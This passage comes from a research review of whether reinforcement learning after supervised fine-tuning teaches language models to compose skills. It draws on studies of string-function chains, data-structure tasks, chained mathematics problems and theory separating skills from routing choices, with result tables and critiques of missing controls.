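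Their pass@k results also differ between the two starting points. When the model began with single skills, it was still ahead after reinforcement learning at 512 attempts. When it began with composite questions, the model before reinforcement learning had caught up by 32 attempts. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found something similar on four older benchmarks, where models also imitated compositions before GRPO. In one of these, SCAN, the model must produce the sequence of actions described by a command such as "jump twice and turn left". On commands that required longer sequences than those in training, GRPO raised accuracy from 11.0% to 18.6% with one attempt, but with ten attempts the score was 23.8% both before and after. This looks like sharpening, though ten attempts is a small number.

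Errors in the biography experiment changed in the same way as those in the string experiment. Cheng and colleagues examined questions that a model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. When the model had begun with single skills, its first mistake moved from 18.5% of the way through the chain to 71.8%, and the share of mistakes involving facts from the prompt fell from 86% to 30%. After reinforcement learning, the model got through most of the chain before failing to recall a fact.

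### Composed practice helps single skills, but not the reverse

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practice on single operations with practice on whole tasks. They represent a task as a dependency graph, in which each node is one use of a skill and an arrow shows that one use needs the output of another. Their experiments cover three kinds of graph:

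- **A chain with one skill:** the model inserts several values into a data structure, such as a list or a search tree, one after another.
- **A chain with several skills:** the model switches between insertions and deletions.
- **A graph that branches and merges:** the model builds a segment tree, which splits a list of numbers into smaller and smaller sections and combines summaries of those sections.

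For each kind, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, either on single operations or on composed tasks. The training inputs had 5 to 10 elements, and the test inputs had up to 30.

Training on composed tasks improved performance on those tasks and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations, but it gave only marginal gains on chains of insertions and little or no gain on mixed chains. On segment trees, accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the inputs grew, although the model hardly ever failed at the individual operations. He and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on mixed chains, where both showed the same asymmetry.

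The two kinds of training had the same number of steps but different numbers of operations. A composed problem with eight operations gives a model eight chances to practise, which may partly explain why composed training did so well on single operations. This extra practice doesn't explain the results on segment trees, where all models were already close to perfect on single operations.

Together with the string experiment, this is good evidence that the reward has to come from composed tasks. It is consistent with the finding of Cheng and colleagues that single skills must come first, if a model needs to get the single skills from somewhere and then practice using them together. He and colleagues used models that could already do most of the individual operations, and their prompts explained the rules. In the biography and string experiments, the model had to learn invented facts or functions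 from scratch. Kong and colleagues address whether a model can learn the single skills from compound traces alone.

#### Why the transfer goes mainly one way

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation with two parts. Errors accumulate over a chain, and the intermediate states in a chain may be rare in single-operation training. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-operation training problems. Under their assumptions,

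probability of failing a composed task ≤ C · ε,

where C measures how poorly the single-operation problems cover the states that occur in correct solutions to composed tasks. To find C, take each kind of state, divide the average number of times it occurs in a chain by its share of the single-operation problems, and use the largest result. For a chain of T steps that the model can complete, C is at least T. With ten steps and an error rate of 1%, the best guarantee that the formula can give is therefore a failure rate of at most 10%.

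The guarantee can disappear when coverage is poor. Suppose every chain passes once through a kind of state that appears in only 0.1% of the single-operation problems. A model that fails only in that state gets 99.9% of single operations right but every chain wrong. Here C = 1/0.001 = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, so C · ε = 1. Branching tasks add another difficulty because several operations can be ready at once, and single-operation problems never require choosing among them.

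Accuracy on chains can also bound the error rate on single operations, because the first operation in a chain is itself a single-operation problem. If a mistake there always ruins the final answer, a model that solves 90% of the chains gets at most 10% of the first operations wrong. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the chain, but it covers only operations like the first ones. It also assumes that the model never repairs a mistake, but one of the string models repaired one on "htoek".

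This argument would apply equally to a model that learned by imitation. It explains why training tasks that combine skills matter, but it gives no reason to prefer training with rewards to training on worked solutions.

#### Imitating clean solutions

For that comparison, He and colleagues trained a model by SFT on traces that a program produced by filling in handwritten templates. Each trace stated the result of each operation in order. On mixed chains, the SFT model did well on inputs of the sizes it had trained on but became much less accurate on larger ones, while the model trained with reinforcement learning lost less accuracy.

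The traces were correct and complete, so this test avoids one weakness of the RFT baseline in the string experiment. But it adds a new difference between the methods. SFT made the model adopt the templates' style, while reinforcement learning let it keep its own approach, which may have worked better on long inputs.

Imitation can teach a model to combine more skills when the training examples include these longer combinations. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained a small model without reinforcement learning to find routes through grids of rooms. The model first learned to cross one room. In each of 12 rounds, a program joined the model's own routes through smaller parts into routes through larger grids, and the model trained on these longer routes. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of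 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%, because errors in the parts became errors in the training examples.

In that experiment, the researchers supplied the rule for joining the parts, which a model trained by reward has to find on its own. The methods can also be combined. Reinforcement learning on composed tasks needs an occasional success, and Shin and colleagues found that a short period of SFT on joined solutions can get it started when the model rarely succeeds without help.

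### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

All of these tasks are artificial, but Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, built composed tasks from ordinary mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The second asks for the simplified form of an algebraic expression that contains the number 1. The composed problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y, and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model needs X to find Y, but the program checks only the simplified expression.

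Xu and colleagues originally wanted to get more out of a fixed set of problems. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems from MATH, the share it solved on every attempt rose to about 75%, and such problems give GRPO no training signal. Chaining two easy problems makes a harder one, so they produced about 199,000 pairs from the same 12,000 problems and trained models on them for as many updates as the models trained on the originals.

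They then tested the models on chains of three problems, which neither training set contained.

| Qwen3 base model | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8B | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14B | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30B-A3B | 58.49% | 78.38% |

If the three parts of a chain were independent, the 4B model's gain would correspond to a rise from 74% to 89% on each part. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the format, since the models trained on single problems had not practised on problems that define X and Y this way. On six standard benchmarks, which don't use the format, the 4B model's average rose from 28.1% to 31.4%. This gain is much smaller but is better evidence of a general improvement.

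Further tests with the 4B model suggest that it benefits more when it has to work out the first problem's answer and use it in the second. With only 12,000 composed problems, the benchmark average was still 30.3%. It fell to 24.8% when Xu and colleagues put the same problems one after the other without connecting them, and to 28.0% when the prompt supplied the intermediate value.

They also took a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 problems it always solved. Sampling more attempts at these problems, up to 32 each, raised the benchmark average from 22.2% to 22.6%, while composing them raised it to 24.9%. Problems that teach the model little by themselves can therefore still be useful as parts of a chain. None of these tests included a model trained to imitate solutions to the composed problems, so they support using composed tasks in reinforcement learning but don't show that imitation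 would do worse.

### When the prompt contains the plan

The most important objection to this evidence is that the prompts already show how to break the problem into steps, as the nested expressions in the string task do. The prompts from He and colleagues list the insertions and deletions in order, and those from Xu and colleagues explain how to get from X to Y. A question about the boss of someone's roommate includes both relations, although it doesn't show which facts are in the prompt and which the model has to remember. In most of these experiments, then, the models learned to carry out a written plan. Finding a plan is a different ability and is often the harder part of solving a real problem.

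A model can still fail to carry out a plan. The starting model in the string experiment saw the same expressions and had learned all the functions, yet it ignored part of the expression in more than half of its depth-3 responses. The objection narrows the claim about what reinforcement learning taught the model, but the improvement was still more than repetition of what the model could already do.

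Yuan and colleagues also report one result on Countdown, a task without a written plan in which the model must combine several numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, for example, it could answer 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers taught a model the basic skills for both Countdown and the string task by RFT, then used reinforcement learning on string problems only.

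Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Training on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training on a mix of single functions and depth-2 compositions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model trained on the mix solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. A model given the same string training but never taught Countdown failed completely.

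Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence of a general skill in composing, which a model can use wherever it knows the parts. A simpler explanation is that training on compositions may have taught the model to keep working and recheck its results, which would also help in a search for the right expression. The comparison with single-function training shows that some reinforcement learning on strings doesn't have the same effect, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to compose or to persist.

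Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Select and Improve*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The natural method for the second kind is to undo the operations, starting with the last. A model whose worked solutions all went forwards made essentially no progress on those problems during reinforcement learning. A model that had seen both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem.

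The prompt listed the operations in each case but didn't tell the model to reverse them, and the model did not learn to do so from reinforcement learning alone. Program synthesis, where the model has to find the whole decomposition, depends even more on what the starting model already knows.

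## The view that reinforcement learning takes whole solutions apart

Yuan and colleagues taught their model each string function separately before asking it to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) takes their result as a sign that a task can be within a model's reach even if the model has never solved it whole, because it may already have the parts. Kong and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the model has seen whole solutions but never practised the parts separately. They argue that a model that imitates long solutions learns the parts fused together, and that training by reward then separates them, so the model can use each part alone or in new chains. In an earlier abstract, they credited this to the exploratory nature of reinforcement learning. In the later version, they also credit imitation with supplying the parts.

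### Skills, routes and hidden choices

Kong and colleagues treat a worked solution as the visible result of a series of hidden choices. The problem descriptor, an abstract version of what the problem asks for, is at the top. The layers below it are choices, each from a limited set of options. A choice near the top might be a strategy, such as substitution or factoring, and a lower one might be a step, such as expanding a bracket. The tokens of the trace are at the bottom. They call this a *hierarchical latent selection model*, "latent" because the trace does not label the choices.

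The choices are of two types. A *skill* is an operation on the current state, such as deleting vowels. A *routing mechanism* determines which earlier results go into the next operation. Suppose func_2 has turned "htoek" into "htk" and func_14 has turned that into "hhttkk". One route passes only the first result to func_10, which turns it into "hTk". Another joins the two results into "htkhhttkk", which func_10 turns into "hTkHhTtKk". The model that skipped func_14 and answered "hTk" in the earlier example had in effect taken the wrong route.

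The experiments use 24 functions, which serve as skills, and 10 routes. A composition lists functions and the route into each one, and the prompt shows it as a code-like expression. The model only has to supply the meaning of each name.

### Why familiar solutions can stay in one piece

Kong and colleagues use the equations x + 2y = 11 and x − y = 2 as one example. If every solution in the training data sets up the equations and then substitutes one into the other, a model could learn the two steps as a single routine. A solution that sets up the equations and then subtracts one from the other would show that the set-up is a separate step. Training data with only one standard solution per problem may lack such contrasts.

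Their first theorem states when the hidden choices are recoverable in principle. Under eight conditions, the distribution of traces determines the choices and the connections between them, up to the names of the options. The proof works from the bottom up:

1. For each hidden choice, find a cue in the text that depends on that choice alone and has more possible forms than the choice has options. Suppose the cue has five forms and the choice two options. Since the cue is linked to the rest of the trace only through the choice, a mixture of two simple components is enough to reproduce the table of their joint probabilities. This unexpected simplicity reveals the choice.
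2. Group the pieces of text that lead to the same predictions about the rest of the trace. Each group is one option.
3. Treat the recovered choices as known and repeat the procedure one layer up.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. For example, each choice must follow with certainty from the layer below it, and no two choices may have exactly the same neighbours. The theorem also applies regardless of training method. A model that learned the full distribution of valid traces by imitation would satisfy it just as well, so the case for reinforcement learning depends on worked solutions showing only part of that distribution.

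That is the subject of the hidden-support proposition. For a problem p, let s(p) be the share of valid solutions, weighted by their probability, that the SFT data reveal. There are then two possibilities: either other valid solutions exist, or the visible ones are all there are. Both would produce exactly the same SFT data, however much of it the trainer collects. The total difference between the two distributions is

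2 × the average of (1 − s(p)).

If the data reveal 70% of the valid solutions, then in the second case the visible solutions have 0.3 too much probability and the hidden ones have 0.3 too little, for a total of 0.6. If a step occurs only in the hidden solutions, there is no way to tell from the SFT data whether it is valid.

Although the data are ambiguous, a network trained on them will still generalise in some way, and pretraining may lead it to learn reusable operations rather than fused routines. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao et al., 2026) reports that supervised training on step-by-step solutions fosters compositional reasoning. It also reports that models trained this way work out intermediate results in earlier layers, which leaves later layers free for the next steps. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which ordinary supervised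 training let small transformers handle many unseen compositions, although other work found that training on a broad range of the parts was not always enough.

The proposition also fits the string task poorly. Kong and colleagues sampled ten responses per problem for their SFT data and kept all the correct ones, so a problem could have several traces instead of one standard solution. The expression fixes both the functions and the routes, so valid traces for the same problem can differ only in things like wording, detours and checks. To separate func_2 from func_14, a model needs problems in which func_2 appears next to other functions, and SFT data can include those too.

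### How a reward can favour a useful step

The enrichment proposition applies once the model makes its own attempts. Suppose a step, such as writing out what func_2 does before applying it, occurs in 10% of attempts, and that attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 include the step and 50 of those succeed. Of the other 900, 90 succeed. The step therefore occurs in 50 of the 140 successful attempts, or 36%.

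In general, let q be the share of attempts with the step, P the overall success rate, and Δ the reward gap, meaning the success rate with the step minus the success rate without it. The step's share among successful attempts exceeds its share among all attempts by

q(1 − q)Δ / P.

Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.14 ≈ 0.26, which takes the share from 10% to 36%. Kong and colleagues state two conditions for an increase:

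- **Reachability:** the model includes the step in some of its attempts but not all of them (0 < q < 1).
- **Reward informativeness:** attempts with the step succeed more often than attempts without it (Δ > 0), and at least some attempts succeed.

The quantity q(1 − q)Δ is also the rate at which the expected reward starts to rise as training makes the step more likely. In the example it is 0.036. If the step occurred in only one attempt in 1,000, with the same reward gap, the rate would be about 0.0004, or 90 times smaller. So a step can be reachable in the proposition's sense and still provide almost no signal. The reward gap measures association, not cause, so training also makes habits more common if they merely tend to accompany correct answers.

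This calculation applies equally to RFT, which keeps the same successful attempts, so the step makes up 36% of its data as well. Like Abdulsalam and colleagues, *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that the two methods are closely related when rewards are 0 or 1: reinforcement learning by policy gradients is equivalent to repeatedly filtering the model's samples by reward and moving the model towards the filtered distribution. The proposition explains how practice with a final-answer check could help, but it gives no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to RFT.

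The two propositions are also in tension. If SFT had taught the model to reproduce only the visible solutions, a hidden step would have probability zero and reinforcement learning could never reward it. Reinforcement learning can help only if the model, after SFT, already produces some steps that its training solutions lacked. The account therefore holds only if imitation generalises, though not reliably, and the attempts remain varied. However, Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning quickly converged on one solution format.

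Kong and colleagues also give a small demonstration in which a model reads four binary digits, writes a two-digit code for each, and then writes a final digit, which alone determines the reward. Each input digit has two acceptable codes. After reinforcement learning, the model's output distribution was closer to the correct one than after supervised fine-tuning alone. They evaluated the model on the inputs it had trained on, so the demonstration does not test new combinations.

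### When the parts fit together in a new chain

Separate parts are useful only if they work together in combinations that the model has never seen. Kong and colleagues prove a second theorem about this, based on what they call local witnesses. In their model, several higher-level choices can constrain the same lower-level one. A local witness is a training example in which that lower-level choice occurred with the same set of higher-level choices. If every lower-level choice constrained in this way in a new problem has a local witness, the parts fit together without contradiction, even though the whole combination is new.

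In a simplified string task, where each function only has to work with the output of the one before it, the meeting points are pairs of neighbouring functions. If one training chain applies func_14 to the output of func_2, and another applies func_10 to the output of func_14, then func_10(func_14(func_2(x))) is covered even if that chain never occurred in training. With 24 functions there are 24² = 576 ordered pairs but 24³ = 13,824 chains of three. Each chain of three contains two pairs, so 288 well-chosen chains would cover every pair, and longer chains would contain no new pairs.

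This shows why a model could generalise to long chains without examples of every chain. But the theorem establishes only that a consistent solution exists and that a model which has learned the local relations could form it, not that a trained network will. Worked solutions can provide witnesses as well as rollouts can.

### Learning single functions from chains of three

The central experiment trained the model only on chains of three functions. SFT made two passes over the data, and reinforcement learning used 16 attempts per problem. To test the model on unseen compositions, the researchers held out whole combinations of functions and routes, not just input strings.

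Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, although neither stage included single-function problems. On unseen compositions of different depths, it raised accuracy by 40.3 points on average. The gain was much smaller on compositions from training, where SFT already did well.

Kong and colleagues also trained one SFT model with 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three, then tested it on unseen chains of four.

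| Training | Accuracy on chains of four |
|---|---|
| SFT on chains of three | 4.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on chains of three | 42.6% |

If the four steps were independent and equally difficult, these results would correspond to success rates of 47%, 62% and 81% per step. A large improvement in the use of each function would therefore be enough to explain the ninefold rise in the last row. Such an improvement still counts as making hidden sub-steps reusable.

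A defender of the sharpening view could reply that a model that gets a function right about half the time already has that function. Kong and colleagues report accuracy, not pass@k, so their results don't show how many of the unseen chains the SFT model could have solved with more attempts.

The advantage of practising on chains agrees with the asymmetry that He and colleagues found in data-structure tasks. They also ran a pilot study on a benchmark in which a model turns requests into calls to software functions. Training on 300 requests that needed one call did not generalise well to requests that needed several, while training on 300 that needed several worked for both. Kong and colleagues' result goes further, because their model did not know the individual functions beforehand.

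### Taking functions and routes away

If reinforcement learning taught a general ability to break solutions into steps, practice on some functions should also help the model use other functions outside the chains in which it learned them. Kong and colleagues tested this with an SFT model that had seen all 24 functions in chains of three. They excluded every chain containing any of 8 chosen functions from the reinforcement-learning data, then tested the model on problems with those 8 functions at depths from 1 to 4.

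Accuracy at all these depths was lower than when the missing functions were put back into the data inside chains. Putting them back as single-function problems helped somewhat, but the benefit did not carry over well to deeper chains. The results ranked in the same order after 1,000 training steps. Adding the single-function problems to the SFT data instead made a negligible improvement.

The model therefore seems to need rewarded practice with func_2 itself to separate it from its familiar chains. By contrast, the model trained by Yuan and colleagues learned to compose one group of functions and could then compose another group that it had only practised singly. The ability to compose functions may carry over to other functions more easily than the ability to separate a function from its surroundings. Forgetting may also partly explain the func_2 result, since the model spent hundreds of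 training steps on chains without the 8 functions and may have lost some of what it had learned about them from SFT.

He and colleagues found a similar limit when a task required a new operation. They trained a model to build binary search trees, which sort single numbers, and tested it on a related structure for points in a plane. That structure requires splitting points along one dimension, which the model had never practised. The model improved only a little on the new structure, and training on it directly produced much larger gains.

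Routes behaved much like functions. Removing one routing mechanism from the reinforcement-learning data reduced accuracy on unseen chains of three and four that used it, and putting it back inside compositions largely restored that accuracy. Shallower compositions worked better than deeper ones. Kong and colleagues suggest that a route is easier to recover from a simple composition. A model also succeeds more often on short problems, so more of its groups of attempts contain a success to learn from.

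### Which problems to use at each stage

If reward separates parts by exposing them in new surroundings, the reinforcement-learning problems should differ from the SFT problems. Kong and colleagues compared four relationships between the two sets of compositions, all at depth 3:

- SFT covers every composition used in reinforcement learning, and others besides.
- Reinforcement learning covers every composition used in SFT, and others besides.
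- The two sets partly overlap.
- The two sets have nothing in common.

The overlap between the SFT and reinforcement-learning compositions made almost no difference to results on compositions from training. On unseen compositions, models did worst when SFT had already covered all the reinforcement-learning compositions, and best when the two sets had no compositions in common. The ranking held in runs of 1,000 steps. Tests with compositions of depth 2, and with other sampling temperatures, numbers of attempts, penalties and reward settings, led to the same conclusions.

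Kong and colleagues attribute the benefit of less overlap to exploration beyond the supervised examples, but less overlap also means more variety. For example, if SFT uses 1,000 compositions and reinforcement learning uses 500, the model trains on 1,000 different compositions when the 500 come from the SFT set and 1,500 when they are new. The comparison did not include a model trained by SFT on all 1,500, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from variety alone.

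Another experiment, which used 131,000 compositions of depths 2 and 3, varied whether the SFT data included all the functions or left out 4. The reinforcement-learning data always included all of them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Functions in SFT | Stage | Seen, depth 2 | Seen, depth 3 | Unseen, depth 2 | Unseen, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | After SFT | 91 | 83 | 30 | 22 |
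| All 24 | After reinforcement learning | 99 | 98 | 67 | 55 |
| 4 left out | After SFT | 90 | 84 | 24 | 15 |
| 4 left out | After reinforcement learning | 99 | 96 | 52 | 36 |

The first two rows contain some of the best evidence that imitation leaves skills tied to their context. After SFT, accuracy on familiar compositions was 91% at depth 2 and 83% at depth 3, or about 95% per step. On unseen compositions of the same functions, it was 30% and 22%, or only 55% to 60% per step. After reinforcement learning, per-step accuracy on unseen compositions was 82% at both depths. These per-step figures are rough estimates because they assume that steps fail independently, but they suggest that reinforcement learning mainly improved how well the model applied the functions in unfamiliar compositions.

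SFT trained the model on tens of thousands of compositions, which probably included almost every pair of neighbouring functions. The model still often failed when those pairs occurred in new compositions, so a lack of examples of the pairs is unlikely to explain the weak SFT results. The model may have needed more practice with the pairs, or a different kind of practice.

The last two rows show how much depends on what SFT provides. A chain of three functions drawn at random avoids the 4 missing from SFT with probability (20/24)³ ≈ 58%. If the model failed every chain with a missing function and otherwise matched the fully trained model, it would solve 0.58 × 55% ≈ 32% of unseen chains of three. It actually solved 36%. At depth 2, the same calculation gives 47%, and the model solved 52%. So if the test used all functions about equally often, reinforcement learning recovered little of what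 SFT had left out, as the reachability condition would suggest. The functions' names are meaningless, so the model would have to guess the right operation by chance.

Kong and colleagues conclude that SFT should cover every skill inside compositions. In their comparison, SFT on compositions of depths 2 and 3 led to better results than SFT on single functions, both on unseen compositions and even on single functions. Cheng and colleagues found that their models generalised best to new relations when they had learned the single skills first. The two findings may not conflict, because the functions Kong and colleagues tested had all appeared in compositions.

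Cheng and colleagues also found that their models gained some ability to answer composite questions while learning the single skills by SFT, before any reinforcement learning. The larger of the two models gained more. Imitation can thus partly teach a model to combine skills it learned singly, as well as partly teach it single skills from composite examples.

### Comparing traces from two Qwen models

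Kong and colleagues also looked for signs of recombination in ordinary mathematics. They collected 643 problems from five sources, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, and generated solutions with two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. A strong language model then made a numbered list of the mathematical skills in the solutions and converted each solution into a sequence of those numbers.

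The Thinking model's solutions contained substantially more distinct pairs and triples of successive skills than Qwen3-4B's. The two models used a similar variety of longer sequences, but Qwen3-4B used them relatively more often. Kong and colleagues treat Qwen3-4B as the SFT model and the Thinking model as the reinforcement-learning model, and they interpret the difference as a sign that reinforcement learning recombines small, reusable pieces.

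Comparing the two models doesn't isolate that difference. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-4B first imitated the responses of larger models. It then trained on its own responses, which moved its token probabilities towards those of a larger model, so it is not a plain SFT model. Qwen describes the Thinking model's training only as "Pretraining & Post-training", which doesn't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

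Qwen also notes that the Thinking model produces longer reasoning. A solution with 10 steps contains 9 pairs of successive skills, and one with 30 steps contains 29, so longer solutions alone could produce more distinct pairs. But they should also produce more distinct long sequences, and Kong and colleagues did not find more of those, so length may not explain the whole pattern. Even so, the comparison gives at most weak support to a theory about reinforcement learning.

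They also studied Google's Gemma-2-2b-it using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features. They then inferred a causal graph among the features active on mathematics problems. Some features appeared to correspond to operations and others to decisions about which operation came next. This suggests that a division into skills and routes can describe a real model. But they studied only one model and didn't compare it with a version from before reinforcement learning, so the result can't show where the division came from.

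### Would more imitation have worked as well?

In the string experiments, reinforcement learning followed SFT. If each batch held 16 problems, 300 steps gave the model about 77,000 more attempts to learn from. Kong and colleagues did not train a matched model by RFT on its own correct attempts at the same problems, or by further SFT on new traces. Their results therefore show that the extra stage works, but not that it has to be reinforcement learning. The RFT run of Yuan and colleagues can't serve as this comparison, because it started from single functions and had its own weaknesses.

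Experiments on mathematics suggest that the amount of imitation matters a great deal. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition-style mathematics problems with either GRPO or SFT. They tested it on mathematics and on twelve broader tasks, such as science questions and action planning. GRPO raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. SFT with one correct trace per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

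That comparison gave SFT much less material, since GRPO had used eight attempts per problem, so Hou and colleagues matched the two methods more closely. When SFT used about 39,000 correct traces, as many as GRPO had produced, it came close to GRPO on the broader tasks. When they added about 98,000 traces that ended in wrong answers, bringing the total up to GRPO's number of attempts, SFT did as well as GRPO or better. They suggest that failed attempts still contain useful correct steps.

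To find out why more traces help, the study used a language model that identified 138 solution methods in the data. Data with more traces per problem covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on the larger sets used those methods more often and solved more questions with them. The models' use of the methods is better evidence than the coverage. Some of the rise in coverage is automatic, because a method counted as covered once it appeared at least 100 times, which is easier in a dataset eight times as large.

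These findings support the idea behind the hidden-support proposition, since a single trace per problem seems to leave out methods that are useful elsewhere. But adding more traces fixed this, and the student model did not need reinforcement learning. Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, draws a similar conclusion from Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and an arithmetic card game. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or surpassed reinforcement learning, including on larger grids and on hands with an extra card.

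Neither study makes up for the missing control. Hou and colleagues took their SFT traces from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and from the student after GRPO training. The student's traces may include solutions it found only because of the reward. Their tests also covered broad reasoning rather than a function the model had seen only inside chains. The direct test would be to have Kong and colleagues' SFT model attempt the same new compositions, then train one copy on its correct attempts and another by reinforcement learning.

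## The view that the starting model decides the outcome

Yue and colleagues found that training by reward narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, while Yuan and colleagues found that such training taught a model to compose skills. Both findings can be right if the models started with different abilities. On this view, what a model learns from rewards depends mainly on what it can do when reinforcement learning begins. Anqi Qu makes this case in *Primitives and Paths* and proposes two measurements that should predict, before training, what rewards can achieve.

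### Whole solutions and single skills

One measurement is effective support for whole solutions, which Qu estimates by pass@k at the largest k the budget allows. The other is coverage of atomic skills, which is how reliably the model carries out each step of a solution when the prompt names the step and supplies its input. Qu uses the lowest score among the skills a problem requires, since an error in one step can make the whole solution wrong. If a model gets func_2 right 95% of the time and func_14 right 40%, its coverage for func_14(func_2(x)) is 40%.

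When both measurements are high, Qu expects *amplification*. The model already finds whole solutions, and reinforcement learning makes them more likely, so pass@1 should rise more than pass@k at large k. A task is *composition-limited* when the model has the skills but rarely combines them. If some attempts succeed, rewards can teach the model to combine these skills, and pass@k at large k should rise as well. A task is *acquisition-limited* when the model lacks both whole solutions and at least one of the skills. Such a model probably needs more supervised training before rewards can help.

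The remaining models solve whole problems but fail the tests of individual skills. Qu suspects that the measurement is misleading here. The model may be solving the problems in an unexpected way or remembering the answers, or the test may present a skill in an unfamiliar form.

The boundaries between these regimes depend on how many attempts the trainer can run. Reinforcing a solution could count as amplification whether it appears once in five attempts or once in 100,000, but the rarer solution is much harder to train on.

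### Two operations and three small models

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. F turns 47193 into 71934, and G then turns that into 01934. Each test problem listed two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

Qu prepared several versions of three small models. Some learned only F by SFT, and others learned F and G separately. Some of each kind then trained on 100 or 300 worked compositions. Every version then received the same 150 GRPO updates, in three runs with different random seeds. The reward was stricter than one based only on the outcome, because a program checked every intermediate string as well as the final answer.

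Each cell in the table gives pass@64 before reinforcement learning, followed by pass@1 before and after it, in percent. The scores come from 150 held-out problems.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0; 0 → 0 | 0; 0 → 0 | 0; 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 compositions | 0; 0 → 0 | 0; 0 → 0 | 0; 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 compositions | 3.3; 0.3 → 17.2 | 2.0; 0.1 → 23.4 | 9.3; 0.5 → 39.9 |
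| F and G | 0; 0 → 0 | 0; 0 → 47.6 | 0; 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 18.0; 6.4 → 45.2 | 63.3; 54.8 → 97.9 | 7.3; 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 89.3; 75.1 → 98.8 | 98.7; 96.0 → 98.9 | 53.3; 19.2 → 86.8 |

The models that had learned F and G separately performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out composition in 64 attempts. They would have solved nearly all of them if composing required only reliable steps. The two Qwen models still solved none after reinforcement learning, so mastering F and G was not enough for them to learn to compose the two.

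Gemma is the exception. Qu later examined its training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems (0.3%) at least once in 64 attempts. If the held-out problems were equally hard, Gemma would solve none of a set of 150 about 64% of the time, so its zero on the test was weak evidence that it could not compose. It may have succeeded in as few as 6 of 128,000 training attempts, or about 1 in 21,000, and this was apparently enough for GRPO to start learning.

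This explanation came after the result, and Qu gives no matching count for the two Qwen models. Gemma's average after training is also hard to interpret, because its pass@64 was 50.0%, barely above its pass@1 of 47.6%. Either the trained model solved about half the problems almost every time and never solved the rest, or the three runs had very different results.

A few hundred worked compositions made a large difference. Qwen2.5 gained 68 points in pass@1 when it started with both operations and 300 compositions. Gemma gained only 3 points with the same preparation because it was already at 96%. Pass@64 also rose strongly where support was low. It went from 9.3% to 55.1% for the Qwen2.5 model that had learned F and 300 compositions, which is more than amplification would predict.

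Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar dependence in their arithmetic task with relabelled numbers. They chained problems so that the answer to one part was used in the next, and trained models with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Models improved substantially if their SFT data had included two-part chains, but otherwise did not improve at all, even though they could solve the individual parts.

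Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model learned to compose functions from rewards after SFT on single functions only. The difference may be that the string model trained on compositions of just two functions, some of which it could already solve, while the arithmetic models had to start with three-part problems.

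Imitation has a related limit. Shin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on 119 single shell commands, then on pipelines that pass the output of one command to the next. They left 30 of the commands out of the pipelines but kept training the model on them individually. The model improved less on pipelines that contained those commands. Training on a command alone and on pipelines of other commands did not fully make up for never having seen that command in a pipeline.

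### A skill that worked only inside compositions

The models that learned F and then 300 compositions never practised G alone, so G was a hidden sub-step. When Qu tested them on G by itself before reinforcement learning, they succeeded 0%, 0% and 1% of the time. Yet they occasionally solved whole problems, all of which required G.

According to the measured skill coverage, these models lacked an essential skill, so rewards should have had little effect. Their pass@1 nevertheless rose to between 17% and 40%, an improvement that effective support did predict. Qu concedes that the experiments do not establish that measuring individual skills gives better predictions than effective support alone.

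The test may have missed a skill the models had. Every single-operation problem in their training used F, so they may have learned to move the first digit whenever a prompt contained only one operation. If so, many of their wrong answers on G would be correct answers for F, which would be easy to check.

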